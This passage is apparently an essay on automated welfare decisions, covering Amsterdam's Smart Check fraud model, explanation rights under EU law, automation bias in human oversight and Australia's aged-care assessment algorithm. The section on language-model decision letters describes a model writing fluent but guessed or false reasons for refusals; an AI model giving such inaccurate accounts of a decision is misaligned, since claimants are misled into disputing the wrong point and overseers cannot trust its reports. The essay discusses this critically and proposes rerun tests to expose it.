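The court did not ban risk profiles. It distinguished SyRI from earlier cases in which agencies had exchanged limited data and used profiles with an objective justification. It also left open whether other safeguards could make up for some secrecy. A parliament could therefore pass a narrower law. The claimants had argued that SyRI's projects produced no results, but the court did not require the state to prove in advance that the system worked. This seems too generous to the state, because if catching fraud is what justifies investigating honest people, someone should have to show how much fraud the system catches.

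### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam's welfare department knew about these failures when it developed its own model, Smart Check. It began the work in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer applicants and find more real problems among them. The city later gave journalists its code and test results. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and the Pulitzer Center's article draw on this material.

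Smart Check scored each application on 15 features, including the applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose a type of model whose predictions are fairly easy to understand, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, so the model rejected nobody by itself.

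The city consulted its Participation Council, which included people on benefits, and dropped some features at the council's request. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring all of them was disproportionate. The city continued, and did not tell its elected councillors about the pilot until the month it was due to start.

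The developers also had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model:

| Share wrongly or rightly flagged | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

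The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests the opposite, since flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often. The results conflict because investigators had found problems at different rates in the two groups, which the figures imply were about 47% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch ones. When these rates differ, an imperfect model cannot equalise all the measures at once. The rates may reflect prejudice, because they depend on what investigators chose to count as a problem.

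Amsterdam chose the second row to spread wrongful investigations evenly across groups. That aim is defensible, but it does not give honest people in every group the same chance of avoiding investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 15 of every 100 applicants in both groups, it would flag 28% of the Dutch applicants who had nothing to investigate and 38% of the non-Dutch applicants who had nothing to investigate.

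To reduce the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality whose applications had needed investigating, and more to those whose applications had not. They did the reverse for applicants with a Western nationality. In tests the gap almost disappeared, and the model appeared better than caseworkers at spotting problem applications.

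The results did not hold up when the city used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in the summer of 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved to be flagged. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

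Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A higher cut-off would have led to fewer investigations, but a low one would not explain why the bias reversed. Chance may have played some part, since there were so few applications to divide among groups. The project manager wanted another year of testing, but the city official responsible for social affairs stopped the pilot in November 2023, saying he would have found such bias very difficult to justify. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

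### The case for risk scoring

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check and went back to caseworkers, but this did not make the process fair. The city's own analysis found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. According to the Pulitzer Center, more than half of the city's investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. Welfare investigations could be just as intrusive before algorithms. In 1984, a Dutch welfare office cut off a divorced mother of three after a neighbour who worked there secretly recorded a male friend's visits. She had to go to court to get her benefits back.

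Random checks avoid such prejudices, but they also burden honest people. In the example of 100,000 claimants, checking 5,750 people at random would find about 58 frauds, while checking the 5,750 people flagged by the model would find 800. To find 800 at random, the agency would have to check 80,000 people, of whom 79,200 would be honest. The best argument for risk scoring is that the model would find as many frauds while bothering only 4,950 honest people.

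The argument depends on the model being as good as its developers say, and Amsterdam's was not. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme found that evidence for the benefits of profiling is often lacking. It recommends that the Dutch government stop existing uses of profiling and check people at random, or check everyone. The government has said it will reply in its response to the commission's final report. Fortune's *Denmark’s renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024) reported that Amnesty International had made similar criticisms of Denmark's welfare algorithms.

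The commission also objects that profiling repeatedly selects the same people for checks. Random checks fall on different people each time, but a cleaner with irregular hours may get a high risk score every year. Checks on people like her then supply most of the new training data, so the next model may give them even higher risk scores.

An agency can reduce both problems by also checking a random sample of claimants. Checking 2,000 at random would turn up about 20 frauds, enough to give a rough idea of how common fraud is and whether the model misses certain kinds. Without such a sample, the agency learns only about people it already suspected. It could also avoid rechecking people for a year or two after clearing them, unless specific new evidence emerged. If the model then found fraud no more often than the random checks did, the agency would have no reason to keep it.

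Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, suggests that preventing fraud might be a better focus than detecting it. For example, before paying anything, the housing office could show tenants the income their employers had reported and ask them to correct any errors.

### People who cannot use the website

Correcting a figure online is easy for somebody with a computer and a good grasp of the language. *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State* (Ranchordás, 2024) argues that governments design digital services for an "average citizen" who needs no help. That leaves out many of the people who depend most on benefits. *The automated gatekeepers of CT's safety net* (Scott, 2026) notes that digital access in Connecticut requires a working phone, internet, data, language access, digital literacy and time. Even a confident user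 may struggle after a bereavement or during a serious illness. The consequences are worse when a fraud model screens claims, because a mistake on a form can look like a false claim.

A state that requires people to report their income should guarantee a way to do it without a computer. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, reached a similar conclusion about residence permits in 2022. It held that the government could require online applications only if it helped people who had difficulty with the site and provided an alternative for those who still could not use it.

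Agencies move services online largely to save money, and an offline alternative would reduce those savings, but it only has to serve a minority. If 5,000 of the 100,000 claimants each needed an hour with an official at €50 an hour, the total cost would be €250,000, or €2.50 per claimant. Relying on relatives and charities would be cheaper for the state, but it would force people to show their finances to whoever is willing to help. AI chatbots can explain forms and help write appeals, but they are little use to someone who can't get online.

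Ranchordás warns against solving the problem with many individual exceptions, which would make the law less consistent. A telephone line and a staffed counter avoid this because they are open to everyone and apply the same rules. They need the same deadlines as the website, and staff who can enter a claim themselves. The state could also use its data to find people who are entitled to assistance but have not applied. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who criticised Smart Check, asks why Amsterdam does not build an algorithm to do this.

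### The right to make a mistake

France gave people a general "right to make a mistake" in a law of 10 August 2018. Someone who breaks a rule for the first time, or makes a factual error when giving information about their situation, escapes a penalty if they put it right, either on their own initiative or after the authority asks them to. The protection covers fines and the loss of benefits as a punishment. It does not cover fraud or bad faith, which the authority has to prove. Other exceptions include penalties that EU law requires and breaches of rules protecting health, safety or the environment.

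Under such a rule, the Dutch authorities would have had to ask for a missing signature before punishing anyone for it. A dishonest claimant could call a lie a mistake, and would sometimes get away with it once. The state would still get its money back if it found the error, and could punish anyone it could prove had intended to deceive.

Protecting only first mistakes is harder on benefit claimants than on most taxpayers. Suppose a careful person has a 2% chance of getting each form wrong. Over five years, someone who files one tax return a year has about a 0.4% chance of making the same mistake twice. A claimant who reports her income every month fills in 60 forms and has about a 34% chance. A fairer rule for benefits would take account of how many forms a claimant completes, or protect every honest mistake that she corrects promptly.

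The French right also leaves the debt in place, so people still depend on fair rules for repayment. The family that was €100 short should have to pay the €100 or, at most, lose a proportionate part of its benefit. Even when a large debt is correct, the state can set repayments that the household can afford. A debt of €9,600 takes eight years to repay at €100 a month, but the Dutch authorities demanded such sums immediately and in full.

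## Telling people that a machine decided, and why

The Dutch authorities would not tell parents what was missing from their files, so parents could neither supply it nor show that nothing was missing. An agency avoids this by telling people that software took part in a decision, how the software works in general, and why it produced this result. Each disclosure lets a person do something different, as the invented housing office shows:

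| What the office discloses | Example | What a tenant can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That software took part | A program, not an official, suspended her payment | Ask for an official, or find out whether other tenants had the same trouble |
| How it works in general | The program suspends every claim with a fraud score above the cut-off | Compare the method with the statute, perhaps with a lawyer's help |
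| Why it produced this result | The program counted two employers in June | Correct the fact, plan around the rule, or object |

A general description can reveal a fault that affects everyone, such as Robodebt's averaging, but a tenant needs the reason for her own result to find out that the office has confused her with somebody of the same name.

### Admitting that a system exists

Agencies often fail to make even the simplest of these disclosures. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees freedom of information, searched the websites of 23 federal agencies that have statutory authority to automate decisions, to see whether a member of the public could find out through simple searches if an agency did so. The OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* (January 2026) reports that four agencies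 disclosed that they automate decisions, nine mentioned the subject without confirming that they do, and ten did not mention it. None of the four clearly explained how they use automation, and none of the 23 had published a policy on it.

The 19 agencies are not necessarily hiding anything. An agency may have the authority to automate and never use it, and the OAIC did not ask the agencies what they do. It found outside evidence of automation at only one of the ten silent agencies, a regulator whose online portal calculates fees automatically. The regulator's website states that it does not use AI in decisions without human oversight. That statement may well be accurate, but it does not inform the public about the older kind of software.

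The Department of Veterans' Affairs, one of the four, lists the services in which it may automate decisions, but a veteran who reads the list still cannot tell whether a computer refused her claim. From 10 December 2026, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, organisations will have to disclose in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions a program makes or substantially shapes. Those disclosures will not tell people whether a program decided their own cases either. Privacy policies and public registers are useful to researchers, but a claimant is much more likely to read her refusal letter, where one sentence would be enough to tell her that a program was involved.

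Australia's freedom of information law also bars an agency from disadvantaging a person by applying an unpublished rule if knowing the rule would have let her lawfully avoid the disadvantage. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner thinks this may oblige agencies to publish more about their systems, perhaps including, in some cases, the data behind them.

### What reasons are for

An official who has to write down a reason must find one that the law allows. The American legal theorist Frederick Schauer argued that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports. If the housing office refuses a tenant because her savings exceed €10,000, it commits itself to refusing everyone with savings above that amount, and later tenants can hold it to that rule.

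Reasons also help other people to supervise officials. Mashaw (2007), in *Reasoned Administration*, points out that officials already have a motive to explain themselves to their superiors, legislators and judges, who all have power over them. A claimant usually has no such power, but if the law obliges officials to give her reasons, she can spot an error and bring it to someone who does. The US Supreme Court relied on a similar argument in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare payments. It held that the decision-maker should state the reasons for a decision and the evidence for them, to show that it rested on the legal rules and on what was presented at the hearing.

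Mashaw finds this account incomplete, because it makes the right to reasons depend on how much they improve decisions. Since American courts weigh a procedure's benefits against its burdens, an agency with very accurate software could argue that giving reasons would add almost nothing. Mashaw answers that a state that coerces people without giving reasons treats each of them as "a mere object of the law" and not as someone who can reason. This objection holds however accurate the software is.

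The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what people need to act for themselves, which she calls informed self-advocacy. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe two abilities this involves: navigating society's rules to reach one's own goals, and contesting decisions. The cleaner, for example, has to know how the office counts income before she can decide whether to take an extra shift, even if no one has made a mistake. If the office later cuts her payment, she has to know why before she can decide whether to object.

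Critics doubt that most people could use an explanation of a learned model. Huang and Grote cite an argument that interpreting such an explanation correctly requires both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field. Vredenburgh proposes providing caseworkers who can help. That would reduce the savings from automation, but it seems more realistic than expecting every claimant to interpret a risk score alone.

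### Whether officials' reasons are the real ones

Sceptics can reply that officials' stated reasons are often not the real ones either. Mashaw draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that people fit their reasons to the relationship they are in. An official might tell a colleague that she refused a request because her supervisor told her to, and give a parliamentary committee a quite different account. The Dutch official who saw a student arrive by car could have written "insufficient need" on the file. Many judicial decisions also come without detailed reasons, or without any, as Katz and Zamir (2025) note in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*. On the sceptics' view, people who demand a full explanation from software are applying a double standard.

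A stated reason can be useful even though, as the sceptics rightly say, it is poor evidence of what moved an official. If the office says it refused a claim because the claimant has savings of €10,400, she can check that figure against her bank statement, whatever the official was thinking. If the stated reason is true and lawful, it may be enough to justify the refusal.

Stated reasons protect people much less when the wrong lies in the motive, for instance when an official refuses people with foreign accents and finds a lawful pretext each time. If software makes the decision, the office can rerun the program with only the applicant's birthplace changed and see whether the result changes. Nobody can do this with an official, so asking more of software is not arbitrary where the extra check takes little effort.

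### "Had your savings been €400 lower"

Checks of this kind are also the basis of the counterfactual explanation, which tells a person what would have had to be different to change the result. Suppose a benefit is open to people with savings of up to €10,000, and the office's record shows that an applicant has €10,400. The office's letter tells her that she would have qualified with €400 less.

When a learned model refuses an application, developers can look for the smallest change to the facts about the applicant that would have led to acceptance, and tell the applicant what it is. They find it by running the model on altered facts, without needing to understand its inner workings. Such explanations are easy to produce and read, and they have become the standard way of explaining a model's decisions to the people they affect.

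Huang and Grote separate two uses of these explanations. Recourse means changing a future decision by changing one's own situation, while contesting means getting a past decision revoked. Someone seeking recourse takes for granted that the refusal was correct, whereas someone contesting it suspects an error. The sentence about the €400 works well for recourse, since the applicant can apply again once her savings have fallen. Whether it also reveals a mistake depends on what went wrong:

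| What happened | Whether the sentence helps her |
|---|---|
| She has €10,400 and all of it counts | Yes, she knows what would have to change |
| She has €9,400, but a clerk typed €10,400 | Only if she knows the limit and works out which figure the office used |
| €1,000 of her savings is compensation that the law ignores | Only if she knows about the exemption |
| The office applied last year's limit, and the limit is now €11,000 | Only if she knows the new limit |

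Huang and Grote discuss a similar case in which a bank refuses a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. They conclude that it would be much easier to show the applicant her record and ask whether it is correct. The benefits office could do the same by writing that it counted savings of €10,400, as the claimant's bank reported on 3 June, and that the limit is €10,000. For a fixed rule, the recorded fact and the rule together give her everything the counterfactual does, and also let her spot the clerk's error or the outdated limit. To cover the compensation as well, the letter would have to list what the office does not count.

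Risk scores are harder to explain because many counterfactuals can be true at once. Suppose the fraud program gives every tenant 20 points and adds 6 for each recent change of address, 7 for each employer and 10 for being born abroad. It suspends payments to tenants who score above 50. A tenant with two moves and two employers who was born abroad scores 56. She would have scored 50 with one fewer move, 49 with one fewer employer, and 46 if she had been born in the country. Any of these changes would have kept her payments going, so the office could truthfully cite any of the three. It could send her the innocuous-sounding explanation about her address and leave out the one about her birthplace, which could win her case.

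An agency that wants to avoid challenges therefore has a motive to pick the harmless explanation, a practice philosophers have called "explanation hacking". Requiring it to report the smallest change would not solve the problem, because in this example the smallest change in points is the one about her address. Huang and Grote argue that a person should be able to rely on any counterfactual that depends on something the decision-maker had no right to consider. The features useful for contesting a decision also tend to be useless for recourse, since nobody can change where they were born, and a single explanation will therefore rarely serve both purposes.

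Discrimination is harder to rule out when it depends on a combination of features. A hiring model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but interview her if she were a white man. Ruling it out therefore requires testing each combination of such features as well as each feature alone. Even if each feature has only two values, that makes 7 tests for three features and 1,023 for ten.

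Sometimes a model relies on a legitimate feature and is still wrong about the person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient has a high risk of chronic fatigue. He is told that the model would not have predicted this if he ate meat. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable, but he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. Only someone who knows how diet, iron and fatigue are linked could spot the error from this explanation.

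Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with a caseworker's help. The limit is necessary because enough answers could reveal other people's data or let someone reconstruct the model. Understanding a model also helps people to game it, which Huang and Grote note is easier for those who are already well placed. With a fraud score, for example, a tenant hiding wages could learn how to stay below the cut-off. An independent caseworker could instead ask the questions and tell her only whether a forbidden feature had affected her result. Huang and Grote leave open how much expense such a right would justify. Even the best explanation won't change a decision unless somebody has the power to alter it.

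### What European law requires

An Austrian woman known as CK wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good, which contradicted its rating.

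In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". The explanation must let them understand which of their data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

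That suggestion does not quite fit the purpose of the right, which the Court says is mainly to let people express their view and contest the decision. As the savings example shows, a counterfactual may leave an error hidden. The GDPR partly makes up for this by giving people a separate right to see and check their own data. CK needed both rights because the explanation she was given did not match her rating.

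Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access to data if access would reveal one. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out such a blanket exception. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The same rule should apply when a benefits office cites its vendor's contract to avoid explaining a decision. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the judgment and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation, Rijo reports.

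The GDPR right covers solely automated decisions, including scores that someone else draws on strongly. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in one respect, because it applies even when an official makes the decision based on an AI system's output. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, the affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, and the system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes access to essential services. Simple fixed-rule software will probably fall outside the Act, so an official who relies on it without using her own judgement may be making a decision that only the GDPR covers.

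It is unclear whether anybody can use Article 86 yet. The EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk AI in July 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed uses. Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not include Article 86 among the postponed provisions, which suggests that it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk was postponed. An agency could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, and a claimant could reply that the list itself is already law. A court would have to settle the point. The EU also postponed the Act's duty to notify people that a high-risk system is involved.

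Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, it is likely to have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar right. It could still matter a good deal to benefit claimants, because agencies often keep an official in the process and then argue that the decision was not automated.

### Explanations that a language model writes

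A language model can turn an agency's records into a clear, polite letter within seconds. Whether the letter contains the reason for the decision depends on the information the model was given.

If a fixed-rule program refused the claim and recorded that savings of €10,400 exceeded the limit, the language model only has to put this into plain words, and the office can automatically check the letter against the program's record. If the model receives a tenant's file and her fraud score, but no account of how the score was produced, any explanation it writes is a guess. It may write that frequent changes of address raised her score, because they usually do, even if her birthplace made the difference. If the language model decided the claim itself, its explanation is just more generated text, and nothing guarantees that the text describes how the model reached the result.

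In the last two cases, clear writing is not evidence of accuracy. The phrase "equal weighting" was easy to understand, but the Austrian court that heard CK's case found clear signs that what Dun & Bradstreet had told her was untrue. A plausible letter that misstates the grounds for a decision would not meet the European requirement to explain the procedure actually applied. It could also do more harm than no explanation, because a claimant might spend months disputing the wrong point.

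An agency can test the reasons given in its decision letters by rerunning cases. Suppose a language model has refused 200 claims and given excess savings as the only reason. The agency runs them again with savings below the limit and everything else unchanged. If 150 now succeed, the other 50 letters were inadequate. Either there was a second ground for refusal that the letter left out, or savings had no bearing on the result. The agency should also change facts that no letter mentioned, such as the applicant's name or birthplace, and look for results that change when they should not. It has to run each version several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same question.

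These tests can expose false explanations, but they cannot prove that the remaining ones are complete, because nobody can try every possible change. It is safer to settle the grounds for a refusal before the letter is written. The program or an official records which condition the claimant failed and on what evidence, the refusal follows from that record, and the language model only words it. Where a finding is reserved for an official, she must make it before the model writes anything. If she only signs the model's draft, the office still cannot tell the claimant why it refused the claim.

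## Giving officials real power over the result

Agencies often defend an automated system by saying that a human makes the final decision. The protection this gives depends on what that person can do. An official who only signs the software's draft is unlikely to catch a wrong refusal.

### Four places for a human

Human oversight is any arrangement by which a person can watch, correct or stop an automated system or its decisions. An official in the invented housing office could take any of four roles:

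| Role | What she does | What she is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding with advice | Reads the claim, treats the fraud score as one piece of evidence and decides | Errors that she and the score share, such as distrust of irregular pay |
| Approving each result | Confirms or rejects each suspension the program proposes | Anything the screen does not show |
| Overriding on judgement | Lets results take effect, but replaces one she thinks is wrong | Wrong results that nobody brings to her |
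| Supervising the system | Watches totals, samples cases and can stop the program | One tenant with unusual circumstances |

An official who decides with advice has the most influence, but if the file opens with a high score, she may read everything after it as evidence against the tenant. The office could ask her to record a provisional view before it shows her the score. That takes longer, but the office would learn how often the score changes her mind.

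Approving each result is the role that most easily becomes a formality, because the program's answer is already on the screen and agreeing takes one click. It still looks safe because a person handles every case. Officials who can override the system, replacing its result with a different one, can concentrate on fewer cases, but someone has to notice which results need changing.

A supervisor can see patterns that don't show up in any single file, such as a jump in suspensions among tenants paid weekly. Faults can otherwise last for years. In Australia, the computer system that penalises job seekers for missing their obligations had faults dating back to 2018, which led to wrongly suspended and cancelled payments. The media reported several of these faults only in late 2024 and early 2025, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. But a supervisor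 who looks at totals will seldom help the individual tenant, so an office that suspends people's rent money also needs an official in one of the other roles.

### What makes the power real

European data protection authorities say in their guidance that a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The official therefore needs the legal power to reach a different result and access to the evidence behind the program's answer. She also has to know the benefit rules and the mistakes the software tends to make.

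An official's competence is of little use if she doesn't have time to examine each case. Suppose she has to approve 200 suspensions in a seven-hour day. If she takes no breaks, she has 2.1 minutes for each. If she spends half an hour on each of ten that look odd, she has 38 seconds for each of the other 190. To give every case 12 minutes, the office would need nearly six officials.

She must also be able to disagree with the program without being penalized. A manager can discourage disagreement, for example, by demanding a page of reasons when she disagrees and none when she agrees. She also takes the blame if she clears a tenant who turns out to be cheating, but if she suspends an honest tenant, she can say she was following the program. The office could reduce this pressure by asking for a short reason whether she agrees or disagrees.

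Officials who nearly always agree with a program may be careless, or the program may usually be right. To find out which, the office could add invented files with deliberately wrong results to the reviewers' work. A reviewer who catches only 3 of 20 such errors provides little protection.

### How officials treat a computer's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's result without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. It also includes missing a problem because the software did not flag it.

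In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee public algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some protect officials' discretion to depart from the result, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green compared the policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. Green also argues that promising oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable, and wants agencies to show beforehand that their form of oversight works. The review did not test the 41 policies in practice, so its conclusion depends on how well the earlier experiments match real offices.

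Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, found less automation bias than this would suggest. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands about decisions on teachers' employment contracts. In the first two, with 605 and 904 participants, people did not follow an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from human experts. In the second, they followed advice more readily when it matched a group stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the experts. This pattern did not appear in the third, with 1,345 civil servants, but that experiment took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials warier. The experiments compared software with human experts, so they cannot show whether people trust both too much.

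In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners choose which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. A tool shows them a risk score, but a technical fault made it display wrong scores for some calls. The screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though departing from it could require a supervisor's approval. The evidence comes from one county and the faulty scores were not randomly assigned, but it shows that experienced staff can resist bad advice at work.

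Those three studies predate most of today's AI, and newer research is also mixed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Combining them helped where people alone did better than the AI alone.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports on a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk score in some pretrial cases and not in others. The score did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's bail decisions, and following the score alone would have been less accurate. However, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) reports on a study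 that gave about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy advice on hiring and lending. They followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice.

Training may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. Those given correct advice from a language model scored 85% on diagnosis, while those given advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73%. The trial was small and used written cases, but the doctors made more mistakes when given faulty advice, even though they knew they should check it.

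The results may be mixed because reviewers do better when they have information the software lacks. The Allegheny screeners had heard the caller, and the Wisconsin judge had more information than a score. An official who sees only the data the program has already processed can do little except repeat its reasoning or guess. This suggests that, for the housing office, a reviewer with time to telephone the tenant would be more useful than one with a better screen.

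### When a reviewer adds errors

Even a capable reviewer can make the results worse. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 20 of those but changes 28 results that were right:

| | Without the reviewer | With the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made by the system | 50 | 50 |
| Errors corrected | 0 | 20 |
| Correct results spoiled | 0 | 28 |
| Errors at the end | 50 | 58 |

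The reviewer corrects 40% of the errors and spoils only 3% of the correct results, but she still adds more errors than she removes because there are 950 correct results and only 50 errors. If *e* is the share of cases the system gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors she corrects and *s* the share of correct results she spoils, she reduces errors only when *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*. At these rates, the system would have to get about 70 cases in 1,000 wrong before she helped. The same reviewer can therefore do more harm as the software improves. If the vendor reduced the system's errors to 10 in 1,000, she would correct 4 and spoil about 30 correct results, leaving about 36 errors.

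The office might still have good reason to keep her, because the mistakes she corrects may be more serious than the ones she introduces. If the 20 corrections save tenants from losing their homes and the 28 spoiled results each pay somebody a month's rent by mistake, most people would accept the exchange. On these numbers alone, she is worth keeping if an average correction matters more than 1.4 times as much as an average spoiled result.

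The office could also let her change a result only when she can point to a relevant fact that the program lacked. She might then correct 15 errors and spoil 5 correct results, leaving 40 errors. Her corrections may expose a fault that programmers can repair for everyone. Her job may have a purpose beyond accuracy, since a person suspected of cheating is arguably owed an accuser who can answer for the accusation.

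If none of these reasons applies, the office should use her time differently. Approving 1,000 cases at 2.1 minutes each takes 35 hours. In that time, she could examine 70 cases for half an hour each. To learn which arrangement works better, the office needs some measure of the right answer. It could ask two experienced officials to decide a random sample of files without seeing the program's or the reviewer's conclusions.

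### Australia's aged-care assessment tool

Australia has recently tried removing officials' power to override algorithms' decisions about home care. Its government pays for older people's care at home through the Support at Home programme. A trained assessor visits or telephones the person and enters their answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the funding level, and another sets the priority category.

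The funding algorithm's result is based on what the person can do, how well someone is already meeting her needs, and "compounding factors" that complicate her care. HelloCare (2025) reports that the department describes this as a rule-based process, not AI. The same answers always produce the same level, but the rules are hard to see. In an October 2025 email included in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), an official writes that the published legal rules set out the first two layers but omit the regression equations, the statistical formulas behind the third. The official adds that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it is not a "black box model".

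The department built the algorithm on 22,002 assessments collected in a three-month trial in 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data, mainly to judge whether it could support a classification system running alongside existing funding assessments. The firm said it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it affect funding directly. It did not examine whether the system would be good enough to justify removing the human decision-maker. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a Senate hearing was told that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. But guidance from May 2025 told assessors that they could adjust the tool's results, HelloCare reports.

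On 1 November 2025, when the new Aged Care Act took effect, the department limited the override to residential care and short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care. For continuing help at home, assessors must accept the algorithm's level. Officials called "assessment delegates" still formally make each decision, but they cannot reject the algorithm's result or approve a different level. At a hearing, Senator David Pocock asked the department what the assessors were for and was told that they were there to run the algorithm.

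The override button stayed on the screen, but the department planned to monitor its use and raise cases that broke the guidance with assessment organisations "as part of our contract management activities". It promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first. But these organisations hold five-year contracts worth $1.5 billion in total, based on figures in the Australian National Audit Office's report *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. Their assessors therefore have a reason to avoid using the button.

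### What the reviews and the Ombudsman found

The older person can ask the department to reconsider. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports 989 requests since November 2025, against 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. The department had finalised 606 of them by early June 2026:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Result changed or set aside | 132 |
| Result affirmed | 92 |
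| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

These figures add up to 541, leaving 65 finalised requests unexplained. Of the 224 requests listed as either changed or affirmed, 59% led to a change. This share is high, but it doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong result. A change may also mean that the assessor entered a wrong answer, not that the algorithm misjudged a correct one. The withdrawals are also hard to interpret, since some people may have accepted the result and others may have given up.

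The industry body Ageing Australia has collected more than 150 examples of wrong results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. These examples can show that a kind of error exists, but not how common it is. A critique published by Aged Care Insite argues that errors compound because the tool combines 11 clinical tests, each with its own error rate, but they need not, because independent errors partly cancel out when a formula adds scores. The critique more convincingly objects that no study shows how well these assessments predict the services people turn out to need. It also suggests that the algorithm may award less than experts would and may underestimate needs related to memory and safety. Assessors did very few of the memory tests in the first half of the 2023 trial, until the department reminded them, though the department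 later drew on much more data.

Opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to restore the override, co-sponsored by the Greens, the Coalition and Pocock. It would let a qualified assessor replace the result if the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who thought the result was wrong could be reassessed. The Senate passed the bill despite opposition from the governing Labor party, according to Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, says the government is blocking the bill in the House of Representatives. Aged Care Insite reports that the Senate also backed a Greens motion to abolish the tool.

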